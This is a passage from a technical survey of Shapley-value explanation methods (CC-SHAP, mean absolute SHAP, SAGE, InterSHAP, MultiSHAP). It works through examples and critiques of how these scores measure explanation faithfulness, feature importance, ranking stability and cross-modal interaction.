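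Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations with high Spearman scores. This raised the scores on new questions and other datasets, but the gains mostly disappeared when they computed the scores with other attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP. They take this to mean that each method captures a distinct notion of importance. For CC-SHAP, this means that "uses the same inputs" is defined only relative to an attribution method and, by the same logic, a masking rule and an output scale.

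### Is similar input use necessary for faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank consider similar input use necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, because a model's answer and explanation could be consistent even if different processes produced them. They therefore don't claim that a high CC-SHAP score proves an explanation faithful.

An explanation can use the same inputs as the answer and still omit the real reason for it. Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is A", and this hint leads the model both to choose A and to write an argument for A that never mentions the hint. The score is high because the hint dominates both profiles. CC-SHAP measures which inputs influenced the wording of an explanation, and these can differ from the ones mentioned in the explanation.

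They also argue that CC-SHAP gets closer to a model's inner workings than tests that compare outputs. This is doubtful, since Shapley values are also computed from the model's outputs on masked inputs. Two networks that gave the same outputs for every masked input would get the same score, however different they were inside. CC-SHAP does avoid specially written edits, which vary in quality, but it still changes the input by masking words.

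Similar input use isn't necessary either, at least in the form CC-SHAP measures. Suppose a film review calls the acting "superb" and the plot "dull", and a model rates the review positive after weighing both. "Superb" raises the probability of that rating and "dull" lowers it, so the answer's profile for the two words might be (0.6, −0.4). Both words make an explanation stating that the superb acting outweighs the dull plot more likely. Its profile might be (0.5, 0.5), which gives a score of 0.20. An explanation mentioning only the superb acting might have the profile (1, 0), which gives a score of 0.83.

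The explanation that includes the evidence against the answer is more faithful, but it gets the lower score because the method keeps the signs. Using magnitudes instead would raise its score to 0.98 and leave the other explanation at 0.83, but it would also bring back the false agreement in the earlier example. Neither choice works for every explanation, because a word can count against an answer and still belong in a faithful explanation of it.

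A weaker requirement is more plausible. A model can't reliably name a decisive word unless its explanation depends on that word somehow, but the rest of the profile doesn't have to match and the signs don't have to agree.

Several recent studies avoid the problem by comparing what an explanation states with what changed the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a phrase into the input and counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions the phrase when the phrase changed the decision and omits it otherwise. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much an explanation helps other models predict the answers to altered questions. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has the model list the information it relied on and counts both omissions and false claims. Such a list could be completely accurate even if its wording depended mostly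 on the instruction to produce a list, which may not have affected the answer.

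## Mean absolute SHAP and SAGE, two scores for a feature's overall importance

MM-SHAP and CC-SHAP start from single predictions, but an analyst may want one number per feature for its importance to the whole model, for example to decide which measurements a hospital should keep collecting. The usual score averages the magnitudes of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset. An alternative, SAGE, computes the Shapley values of a different game, which credits features for making the model more accurate. The two scores can be completely different for the same feature.

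### Averaging the magnitudes

For $N$ data points, the mean absolute SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\big|.$$

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) traces the recommendation to use mean absolute SHAP to a 2020 paper by Lundberg and colleagues. Averaging the signed values wouldn't measure importance. If the features are independent, every feature's SHAP values average to zero over the data, because they measure departures from the average prediction.

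With absolute values, the score loses efficiency and additivity, as MM-SHAP did, and it also hides the direction of each effect. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared explanation methods on a network they trained to forecast a simple chaotic system with known equations. The sign of the attributions most sharply distinguished one family of methods from another.

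### A game about the model's errors

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. The players are the features, and the value of a coalition is the amount by which knowing those features reduces the model's expected loss:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\emptyset,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\big].$$

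Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error, and $f_S$ is the model's average output given only the features in $S$. With no features, the model always returns its mean prediction, so $v(\emptyset)=0$.

Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal chance. The correct answer is $y=x_1$, but the model predicts $x_1+x_2$.

| Features known | none | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | both |
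|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0 | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
| Expected squared error | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Value $v(S)$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Feature $x_1$ reduces the error by 1 whether it is added first or second, and $x_2$ increases it by 1 either way. Their SAGE values are therefore 1 and −1. These sum to the model's total gain, which is 0 because its predictions are no better than always predicting 0. The ordinary SHAP values for a prediction are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so mean absolute SHAP is 1 for both features.

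SAGE values are also averages over data points, and here additivity does justify the averaging, because the game for each data point has the same players. In each game, a coalition's value is the reduction in that point's loss. The Shapley values are 0 and 0 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, and 2 and −2 when they differ. The two cases are equally common, so the averages are again 1 and −1.

Covert and colleagues defined $f_S$ with conditional expectations, but in their experiments they filled in hidden features independently. As with SHAP, this changes the cooperative game, and only the conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

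The conditional definition also connects SAGE to information theory. If a classifier predicts the true probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, a feature's SAGE value is a weighted average of the information the feature adds about the label beyond what each set of other features provides. This average can't be negative, so a negative value, apart from estimation error, means that the model's predictions could be better.

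### Use and usefulness

Mean absolute SHAP measures how much a model uses a feature. Its calculation doesn't use the correct answers, so both features in the example would score 1 whatever $y$ was. SAGE measures how useful the feature is to the model. The model uses $x_2$ as much as $x_1$, but $x_2$ only adds noise.

An auditor checking whether a lending model depends on sex needs to measure how much the model uses it, as mean absolute SHAP does, because SAGE can be zero for a feature that affects every prediction. If the correct answer in the example were $x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, the model would give $x_2$ twice its proper weight, which causes as much error as ignoring it. The SAGE value of $x_2$ would then be zero, although $x_2$ would still move every prediction by 1. Someone deciding whether $x_2$ is worth collecting needs SAGE instead, because a mean absolute SHAP of 1 doesn't show whether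 $x_2$ makes the predictions more accurate.

Mean absolute SHAP is calculated from Shapley values, so it doesn't necessarily keep their properties, and each one has to be checked. A SAGE score is itself a Shapley value, for a game whose payoff is the quantity of interest, so it has all of the properties.

We can also design a measure of use the second way. If we replace the correct answer $Y$ with the model's own output, SAGE with squared loss divides the variance of the predictions among the features. The scores in the original example are then 1 and 1, which sum to the variance of 2. For a model that returns $2x_1+x_2$, the scores are 4 and 1, so $x_1$ accounts for 80% of the variance. Mean absolute SHAP gives 2 and 1 for this model, and their total of 3 has no similar meaning.

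This kind of design requires a meaningful number for every coalition. Loss and variance provide one, but it is less clear what number would represent the agreement CC-SHAP measures between an answer and its explanation. The axioms also don't show that the game fits the analyst's question, as the SAGE value of zero in the audit example illustrates.

### SAGE's experiments

Covert and colleagues tested whether adding up the scores of a set of features predicts how well a model performs with only those features. They drew 5,000 random feature sets for each of four datasets and 1,500 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained a new model on each set. The table shows the correlation between a set's total score and the new model's performance. The permutation test shuffles one feature at a time and measures the increase in loss. Ablation retrains the model without one feature, and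 the single-feature method trains a model on each feature alone.

| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation test | Single feature | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.9937 | 0.9918 | 0.9666 | 0.9779 |
| Bike demand | 0.9815 | 0.9798 | 0.9587 | 0.9651 |
| Credit quality | 0.9565 | 0.9571 | 0.9542 | 0.2621 |
| Breast cancer | 0.8611 | 0.8581 | 0.8718 | −0.0371 |
| MNIST | 0.4868 | 0.4855 | 0.4865 | −0.4536 |

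SAGE came first on three datasets and second on the other two, but it never beat the much simpler permutation test by more than 0.003. The feature sets varied widely in size, and larger sets usually allow better predictions, so even a method that scored every feature equally would probably show a positive correlation. The experiment didn't test mean absolute SHAP, so it doesn't show whether that score or SAGE predicts performance better.

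On MNIST, models trained on the pixels that SAGE ranked highest were more accurate than those trained on other methods' top pixels. The single-feature method was better at finding pixels that didn't matter.

Another experiment used SAGE to look for corrupted inputs in the bank marketing data. Shifting the month by one in a test set made the month's SAGE value fall well below its value on clean data. Changing call durations from minutes to seconds or hours also visibly changed the SAGE values. Mean absolute SHAP might change as well, but it couldn't show that the model's accuracy had suffered. SAGE can show this only if the correct answers are available for the new data.

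SAGE also takes less computation than explaining the loss on every data point and averaging the results. Averaging took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs to reach the same values. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that they required each individual explanation to be precise, and that a looser requirement would narrow the gap.

### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Analysts often drop features with a low mean absolute SHAP. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that this can fail even when the score is zero. They considered interventional SHAP values, which depend on the model's output for combinations of feature values that may never occur in the data. Their counterexample uses data that lie on a ring.

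A smaller version has four equally common data points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The model returns $x_1$ if $x_2$ is 0 and $-3x_1$ otherwise, so its output equals $x_1$ on all four points. At (1, 0), fixing $x_1$ and drawing $x_2$ from the data gives an average output of −1, because the output is 1 half the time and −3 the other half. Adding $x_1$ first lowers the average output from 0 to −1, and adding it second raises it from 0 to 1. These changes average to 0, which is the SHAP value of $x_1$ at this point. It is also 0 at the other three points. Mean absolute SHAP is therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, even though $x_2$ alone can't distinguish (1, 0) from (−1, 0).

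Bhattacharjee and colleagues address this problem by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The scores then reflect how the model behaves on the unfamiliar combinations of feature values. In the small example, both features score 1/2.

They proved that a feature with a low score after shuffling is safe to drop, in the following sense. If a model with $d$ features returns values between 0 and 1, and a feature's score is at most $\epsilon$, then some function of the other features matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. They proved a similar result for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, that holds no matter how poorly Kernel SHAP approximates the true values.

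The bound is loose. With 20 features and a score of 0.001, it allows an error of 0.4, while always predicting 0.5 would guarantee an error of at most 0.25. The bound is also only for error on the shuffled data, so the error on real data could be larger.

SAGE has the same weakness when it fills in hidden features independently. If the correct answer in the small example is $x_1$, the model makes no errors on real data. The conditional definition gives $x_1$ a SAGE value of 1/2 and $x_2$ a value of 0. The version used in the experiments gives them −1/2 and 1, which makes the only informative feature look harmful.

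### Feature selection and the axioms

*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) raises a different objection, that the axioms themselves can work against choosing a good set of features. This objection applies even to exact Shapley values.

One of the counterexamples is a taxicab game with Shapley values of 1, 3 and 6. Three people whose separate fares would be 3, 7 and 10 share a taxi, and a group pays the fare of whoever travels farthest. All three split the first 3 equally, the two who go farther split the next 4 equally, and the last person pays the remaining 3.

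If the people are features and the fares measure accuracy, the third feature alone reaches 10, as much as all three together, so the other two are unnecessary. They still get 4 of the 10 points because they would improve accuracy if the third were missing. An analyst who kept the top features until they accounted for 90% of the total would keep the second feature even though it adds no accuracy.

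The highest-ranked features can also be the wrong ones to choose. Suppose a feature worth 10 has an exact copy, and a third feature always adds 4. By symmetry, the copies score 5 each, and the third feature scores 4. The two copies rank highest but are worth only 10 together, while one copy and the third feature are worth 14.

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) also question whether a feature's importance should depend on its contribution to every possible smaller model, and whether importance should add up when features interact.

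One reply is that the Shapley axioms were never meant for feature selection. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), by the researchers who proposed SAGE, points out that the axioms don't apply directly because selection produces a set of features instead of dividing a total among them. Methods that search for the best set have their own versions of symmetry and the null player property, but apparently no counterpart to efficiency or additivity. This is a good reason to select features with such a method, but it doesn't justify selecting them by their Shapley values.

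*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proposes a different axiom, that a feature should get zero importance exactly when it provides no information about the answer beyond what the other features provide. SAGE violates this axiom. In the paper's example, the answer depends on only one of two features, whose correlation is 0.6, yet the other feature also gets a positive score. For a perfect model and squared loss, the conditional definition would give that other feature 18% of the total, the average of the 36% of the variance it explains when added first and the 0% it explains when added second.

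The new axiom would give zero to the two unnecessary features in the taxicab game. But if two features are exact copies, both would get zero even when the information they share is useful, because neither adds anything to the other. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others.

### Do the rankings survive retraining?

Several studies have retrained models and checked whether the same features ranked highest each time. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), one feature ranked first in 96 of 100 credit-default models and second in the other four. Features in the middle of the ranking often changed places.

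*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared models trained with different random seeds on 47 features. It measured the overlap between two top-five lists as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear on either list, so two lists with three features in common would score 0.43. The average overlap was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests, and 0.38 for a simple neural network.

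The full feature rankings from different types of model were highly correlated (0.83 to 0.98), but their top-five lists overlapped by only 0.44 on average. The correlations were high because most features barely mattered in any of the models. A correlation over the whole ranking can therefore be a poor guide to whether the most important features are stable.

The choice of score also affects which features rank highest. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) reports that six rankings based on Shapley values, including SHAP and SAGE, could select noticeably different top-five features for a neural network.

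Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some instability in feature rankings is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, and retraining can produce equally good models, some relying more on income and others on debt ratio. A faithful ranking must place income higher for some models and debt ratio higher for others, so it changes with retraining. Keeping it stable requires giving up faithfulness or allowing ties. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

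The proof doesn't mean SHAP is wrong about either model. An auditor examining the model a bank uses would want to know which feature it relies on. The instability is a problem for someone who treats that model's ranking as a fact about borrowers.

For that purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging mean absolute SHAP over many retrained models and reporting a tie if two features remain too close to separate. Separating two features takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the average gap between their scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. If the gap follows a bell curve, this leaves a 5% chance of ranking the pair in the wrong order. A gap half its standard deviation requires 11 models, and a gap one tenth of its standard deviation requires 271.

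Whitehouse and colleagues address the uncertainty in mean absolute SHAP that comes from limited data. They define it for the true relationship between the features and the average outcome, which the trained model only approximates. Plugging the trained model into the formula gives a biased estimate, and ordinary confidence intervals are generally invalid. They derive corrections that give valid intervals, replacing the absolute value near zero with a smooth approximation. Their method works only when mixing features from different data points always produces combinations that could occur, so it doesn't cover perfectly correlated features.

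## InterSHAP, a score for how far inputs work together

Different games can have the same Shapley values. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 when it receives both an image and a text. The two inputs might have no effect alone, each might add 1/2 regardless of the other, or either one might be enough to raise the output by 1. In all three cases, the image and the text each have a Shapley value of 1/2.

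| Game | Neither | Image | Text | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Addition | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Duplication | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |

Any score computed from the Shapley values alone, such as MM-SHAP's modality shares, is the same for these games. To measure cooperation, an analyst needs the outputs for the coalitions. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) use these outputs to compute InterSHAP, which is the interaction between modalities as a percentage of a model's behaviour.

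### The Shapley interaction index

The last column of the table is what the image and text add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone. For players $i$ and $j$ joining a coalition $S$, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

With more than two players, this number depends on who else is present. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, averages it over coalitions:

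$$I_{ij}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{S}\binom{n-2}{|S|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

Here $S$ runs over the coalitions without $i$ and $j$, and each size of coalition gets the same total weight.

Equivalently, $I_{ij}$ is player $i$'s Shapley value when $j$ is always present, minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always absent.

The index keeps additivity, symmetry and the null player property. A null player has no interaction with anyone, and neither does a player that adds the same amount to every coalition. These three properties don't uniquely determine the index, so Grabisch and Roubens also needed an axiom linking interactions to the values of smaller games. The index doesn't keep efficiency. In the cooperation game, the Shapley values already sum to 1, and adding the interaction would bring the total to 2.

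InterSHAP avoids this double counting by separating main effects from interactions. It gives each player half of every interaction, $\phi_{ij}=\phi_{ji}=I_{ij}/2$, and defines the main effect as the rest of the player's Shapley value:

$$\phi_{ii}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\phi_{ij}.$$

All the main effects and interactions then sum to the change in the output. With two modalities, a main effect is what a modality adds on its own. In the caption example, with the whole text as one player, the text's main effect is 0, the image's is 0.1, and the interaction is 0.5, which add up to the rise of 0.6.

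### From the index to a percentage

To score a dataset, InterSHAP averages each $\phi_{ij}$ over the inputs, takes the magnitude $\Phi_{ij}$ of each average, and computes

$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\Phi_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}}.$$

The cooperation game scores 100% and the addition game 0%. The duplication game has main effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction of −1, so it scores 1/3, or 33%. A high score means that the modalities' effects don't just add up. It doesn't show whether the modalities complement or duplicate each other, because it uses the sizes of the effects and ignores their signs. The caption example scores 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

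Unlike MM-SHAP, InterSHAP takes magnitudes after averaging over the dataset, which lets random errors cancel. But real interactions can cancel too. Suppose a model computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Seeing both inputs raises the probability of "true" for half the data points and lowers it for the other half, so the average interaction is zero. Using the probability of the model's predicted answer avoids this, because seeing both inputs always raises that probability. A local version of InterSHAP takes magnitudes for each data point separately.

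### Tests on data with known interaction

Wenderoth and colleagues tested the score on synthetic datasets of 20,000 samples, where they controlled which modality held the information. The table shows the results for two modalities as percentages.

| Information in the data | Exact XOR function | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| In one modality only | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Only in the combination | 99.7 | 98.0 |
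| The same in both modalities | – | 38.6 |
| None | – | 57.8 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the score detects interaction between two modalities. The last two show that a model's interactions can differ from those in its data. When both modalities held the same information, the network still used them jointly, although either alone would have been enough. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) draws the same distinction and measures interactions as properties of the data, before anyone trains a model.

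The network in the last row had nothing useful to learn and predicted no better than chance, yet interaction between its inputs accounted for over half its behaviour. Wenderoth and colleagues consider it a strength that the score doesn't depend on accuracy, as Parcalabescu and Frank do for MM-SHAP. But this also means a high score is not evidence that a network combines its inputs well.

On medical data, InterSHAP was at most 1.9% for networks that classified blood-forming cells from RNA and proteins. But this average hid the interaction for a rare cell type, which made up only 97 of the 7,132 cells. When the network predicted that type, the average probability rose from 0.007 to 0.529, and interaction accounted for 0.45 of the rise.

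### Pairs are not enough for three modalities

When the information lay in the combination of modalities, the network's InterSHAP score fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues think this is probably because their larger datasets required less cooperation between modalities and the networks learned them less well, but they couldn't rule out a problem with the score itself.

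InterSHAP can understate cooperation among three or more modalities because its index measures only pairs. Suppose the output rises by 1 only when all three modalities are present. Each Shapley value is 1/3 and each pair's index is 1/2. The three pairs sum to 1.5, so the main effects must be −1/6 each to bring the total back to 1, even though no modality does anything alone. InterSHAP divides the 1.5 from the pairs by the sum of the absolute values of all the terms, which is 2, and gives 75%. The same game with four modalities scores 67%, so the score falls as modalities are added even though the output still depends entirely on their cooperation.

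Wenderoth and colleagues name two alternative interaction indices, both of which include efficiency among their axioms. The Shapley-Taylor index counts only what each part does alone as a main effect. In this game it gives each pair 1/3 and no main effects, so the score would be 100%. Faith-SHAP fits main effects and pair terms to reproduce the outputs of all coalitions as closely as possible, much as Kernel SHAP does with main effects only. Here it gives the same numbers as InterSHAP, so the score would be 75%. Isolating what each part does alone and reproducing the outputs are both reasonable aims, but they lead to different scores.

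InterSHAP also takes more computation as the number of modalities grows. It needs the model's output for every coalition of modalities, so each input takes four model runs with two modalities and 16 with four. The number of features within a modality doesn't affect the number of runs, because the method hides each modality as a whole.

### Interactions between words and image patches

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, apply the index to single words and image patches. For an image of 49 patches, this gives a table with 49 interactions for each word. They call positive entries "synergistic" and negative ones "suppressive". The synergy ratio is the sum of the positive entries divided by the sum of the absolute values of all entries.

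In the caption example, the index is 0.55 for T1 and the image, and −0.05 for T2 and the image. The synergy ratio is 0.55/0.60, or 92%. The method doesn't measure the interaction between the two words.

Wang and Wang find both kinds of interaction in right and wrong answers. A model asked "Are both dogs white?" about a picture with one brown dog correctly answered no, with a synergy ratio of 0.41. When asked the colour of a bottle top, the model answered wrongly, with a ratio of 0.62. Wang and Wang attribute the first answer to suppression, which filtered out misleading evidence from the white dog, and the second to false synergy with colourful objects nearby. These are plausible readings of two heat maps, but the ratio alone doesn't predict whether an answer is right.

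The direction of the effects is also uncertain for wrong answers, because the paper describes the output as the logit of the predicted answer but then defines it as the logit of the correct one. Synergy would support the mistake under the description but count against it under the definition.

Estimating so many interactions is slow. With 128 sampled coalitions, one input took 70 seconds on a laptop. Each interaction's estimate uses only the coalitions that lack both the patch and the word. If the sampling is uniform, that is about a quarter of them, which gives roughly 32 differences to average. Random errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they pull the synergy ratio towards 0.5. The ratios of the ten published examples run from 0.41 to 0.62, and the true ones may be further from 0.5.

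The published algorithm also gives every coalition the same chance of selection, so it estimates the interaction version of the Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley interaction index. With 49 patches and ten words, nearly all the sampled coalitions would contain between a third and two thirds of the other parts. The paper's text, however, describes sampling spread over coalition sizes, which could match the Shapley weights, so it is unclear which index the results represent. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues deliberately use Banzhaf interactions in FIxLIP, a method for explaining models that match images with text.

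### Mostly additive predictions of cancer survival

A model with two modalities can perform better because it has learned how they interact, or because it adds two separate pieces of evidence. Researchers often assume the first explanation. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, tested this assumption on models that predict survival with glioma, a type of brain tumour. They used tissue images and gene activity from 575 patients and compared four ways of combining the two. The concordance index is the chance that a model correctly orders two patients by survival time.

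| Fusion method | Concordance index | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network on joined features | 0.636 | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.0% |
| Multiplied features | 0.819 | 3.7% |
| Gated weighting | 0.807 | 4.5% |

Tissue images accounted for 37% to 44% of the models' behaviour and gene activity for 52% to 60%. Even the model that multiplies features from the two modalities was almost additive. Swift and colleagues conclude that the gains in accuracy came from combining complementary evidence. They note that interactions could also have disappeared earlier, when separate encoders compressed each modality.

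Swift and colleagues' formula differs from the original. In their worked example, the log-risk is 0 with neither modality, 0.4 with images alone, 0.6 with gene activity alone and 1.05 with both. The original definition gives main effects of 0.4 and 0.6 and an interaction of 0.05, for a score of 4.8%. They use the full Shapley values as main effects, although these already contain the interaction, and add only half the interaction. They report a score of 2.4%. If their software used this formula, the scores in the table would be roughly 6% to 10% under the original definition. But the printed formula would give 33% for a pure XOR, and they report 99.7% on synthetic XOR data, so the software may have used the original. The models are mostly additive in either case.

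Swift and colleagues also report that better models show less interaction, but the evidence is weak. It depends largely on the simple network, which had by far the worst predictions and the highest score. In a separate ten-fold cross-validation, the same type of network scored 1.05%, which would be the lowest in the table.

The masking method affected the score more than the fusion method did. Replacing a hidden modality with its average gave the cross-attention model a score of 3.03%, and replacing it with another patient's data gave 3.51%. Replacing it with zeros raised the score to 12.13%, which Swift and colleagues attribute to zeros creating inputs unlike any in the data.

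### What a rise from 1.34% to 2.54% supports

In 2026, several papers on training methods cited higher InterSHAP scores as evidence of better fusion. In *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues added a training objective for information available only when the modalities are combined. Across 15 random seeds, adding the objective raised the average score from 1.34% to 2.54% on MIMIC, a set of hospital records, and from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset. They call this "strong empirical evidence" that the objective encourages richer interactions.

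The result on MIMIC is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds ($p=0.003$). The effect is small, though, since main effects account for over 97% of the measured behaviour. On the same database, Wenderoth and colleagues found scores of 1.2% and 6.8% for two architectures predicting diagnosis codes. On two smaller datasets, MOSI and MUSTARD, the scores varied too much to compare Wen and colleagues' method reliably. *HRIL* (2026) nevertheless cites the highest average score on MOSI as evidence for its own training method.

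A ratio can also rise without any increase in interaction. If the interactions stayed the same size and the main effects halved, 1.34% would become 2.64%. The absolute sizes of the interactions and main effects would show which had changed.

Another possible cause is the model's confidence. In an invented classifier, each modality adds 1 to the log odds, so the modalities don't interact on that scale. The probability is 0.5 with neither modality, 0.731 with either and 0.881 with both. The second modality adds less to the probability because the probability is already high, so InterSHAP is 15%. If each modality adds 2 to the log odds instead, the model is more confident and the score rises to 27%, although the modalities still don't interact on the log-odds scale. Swift and colleagues avoided a similar problem by explaining the log-risk, because converting it to risk would turn added effects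 into multiplied ones.

The training method in *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) raised the InterSHAP score from 5.22% to 10.31% on a dataset of emotional speech and from 12.10% to 18.21% on one of human actions. Its standard fusion module joins the modalities with a single linear layer. If that layer produces the logits, the modalities can't interact on the logit scale, and any interaction in the probabilities comes from converting logits to probabilities. Repeating the measurement on logits would show whether this is the case.

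Chen and colleagues support their scores with a second test, the model's accuracy on inputs that it gets wrong when given either modality alone. This accuracy rose from 5.92% to 9.98% on the speech data. The gain is more direct evidence of useful fusion, but it doesn't require interaction either. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to anger, 0.4 to fear and 0.1 to sadness from the sound, and 0.1 to anger, 0.4 to fear and 0.5 to sadness from the video. If the right answer is fear, both predictions are wrong, but averaging the probabilities makes fear the most likely.

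*InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports higher InterSHAP scores and accuracy gains of 5.9 percentage points on each of two datasets of hateful content, where the meaning often depends on image and text together. The method hides parts of each modality during training, which could change how the model responds to hidden modalities, and so its InterSHAP score, even if its predictions from complete inputs stayed the same. The accuracy gains don't have this problem, so they are the better evidence that the method helps.

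## Cases where the axioms hold and the scores mislead

A SHAP value of zero does not always mean that a feature made no difference to the prediction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) presents a small model in which one feature determines the prediction but gets a score of zero, while the other gets all the credit even though it could take any value without changing the prediction. These scores are exact Shapley values and satisfy every axiom.

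### A decisive feature with a score of zero

The model is a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. If $x_1=1$, it returns 1. If $x_1=0$, it returns −1/2 when $x_2=0$ and 3/2 when $x_2=1$. The input to explain is (1, 1). All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent, which makes the conditional and interventional value functions equal.

| Features known | none | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | both |
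|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 3/4 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |

Adding $x_1$ first raises the average output by 1/4, and adding it second lowers it by 1/4. The two changes cancel, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0. Adding $x_2$ first raises the average output by 1/2, and adding it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is 1/4.

The attributions sum to 1/4, the difference between the prediction and the average, as efficiency requires. The null player axiom allows $x_1$ to score zero when its effects cancel, and $x_2$ is not a null player because it changes the average when $x_1$ is hidden. Symmetry doesn't apply because the features contribute differently. Sundararajan and Najmi's stricter Dummy property also holds, since the model uses $x_2$ when $x_1=0$.

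The misplaced credit can be arbitrarily large. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) replace −1/2 and 3/2 with $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is still 0, while that of $x_2$ is $\alpha$. With $\alpha=100$, $x_2$ gets a SHAP value of 100, although changing $x_2$ would leave the prediction at 1.

The exact zero depends on $x_2$ equaling 1 half the time, but the ranking holds more broadly. If the features in the original tree are independent and $x_2$ equals 1 less than three quarters of the time, $x_2$ has the attribution of larger magnitude, regardless of how often $x_1$ is 0.

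### Relevance and sufficient sets

Létoffé and colleagues judge SHAP scores against a definition of relevance taken from logic. A set of features is *sufficient* for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

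In the tree, fixing $x_1$ guarantees an output of 1. Fixing only $x_2$ doesn't, because the output could be 3/2. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore $\{x_1\}$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. Looking for the smallest changes that alter the prediction gives the same answer, since the only such change is to $x_1$ alone. The two approaches always agree on which features are relevant.

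For numerical outputs, the analyst must choose how close two outputs have to be to count as the same prediction. The 2024 paper sets this tolerance at 0.5, which is too large for its own example. At that tolerance, 3/2 counts as the same as 1, so $x_2$ is sufficient by itself and both features are relevant. Any smaller tolerance gives the intended result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the same tree and avoids the problem by requiring equal outputs.

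They call SHAP scores misleading if a relevant feature gets zero or an irrelevant feature doesn't.

### Beyond a single tree

The earliest counterexamples from this group were classifiers. In one, a decision tree assigns inputs to the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. The only relevant feature gets a SHAP value of 0, and two irrelevant features get 1/12 and −1/2. But the calculation averages class labels as though they were quantities, so renaming the classes would change the scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, which does not apply to the regression examples.

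A tree's output also jumps from one value to another, so Létoffé and colleagues constructed a continuous model as well. Its two features range from 0 to 2, and its output follows a different formula in each quarter of the square:

| | $x_1\le 1$ | $x_1\ge 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2\le 1$ | $x_1$ | $2x_1-1$ |
| $x_2\ge 1$ | $7x_1x_2-6x_1-7x_2+7$ | $-x_1x_2+3x_1+x_2-2$ |

The formulas agree where the quarters meet, so the output has no jumps. The model is also Lipschitz continuous, so the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. When $x_1=1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. If all inputs are equally likely, the four averages for the input (1, 1) are again 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, which give the same SHAP values as before, 0 and 1/4. (The 2026 overview gives $x_2$ a value of 1/2, which is the value for a steeper version of the model.) Létoffé and colleagues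 report that the problem also occurs in models that are differentiable any number of times.

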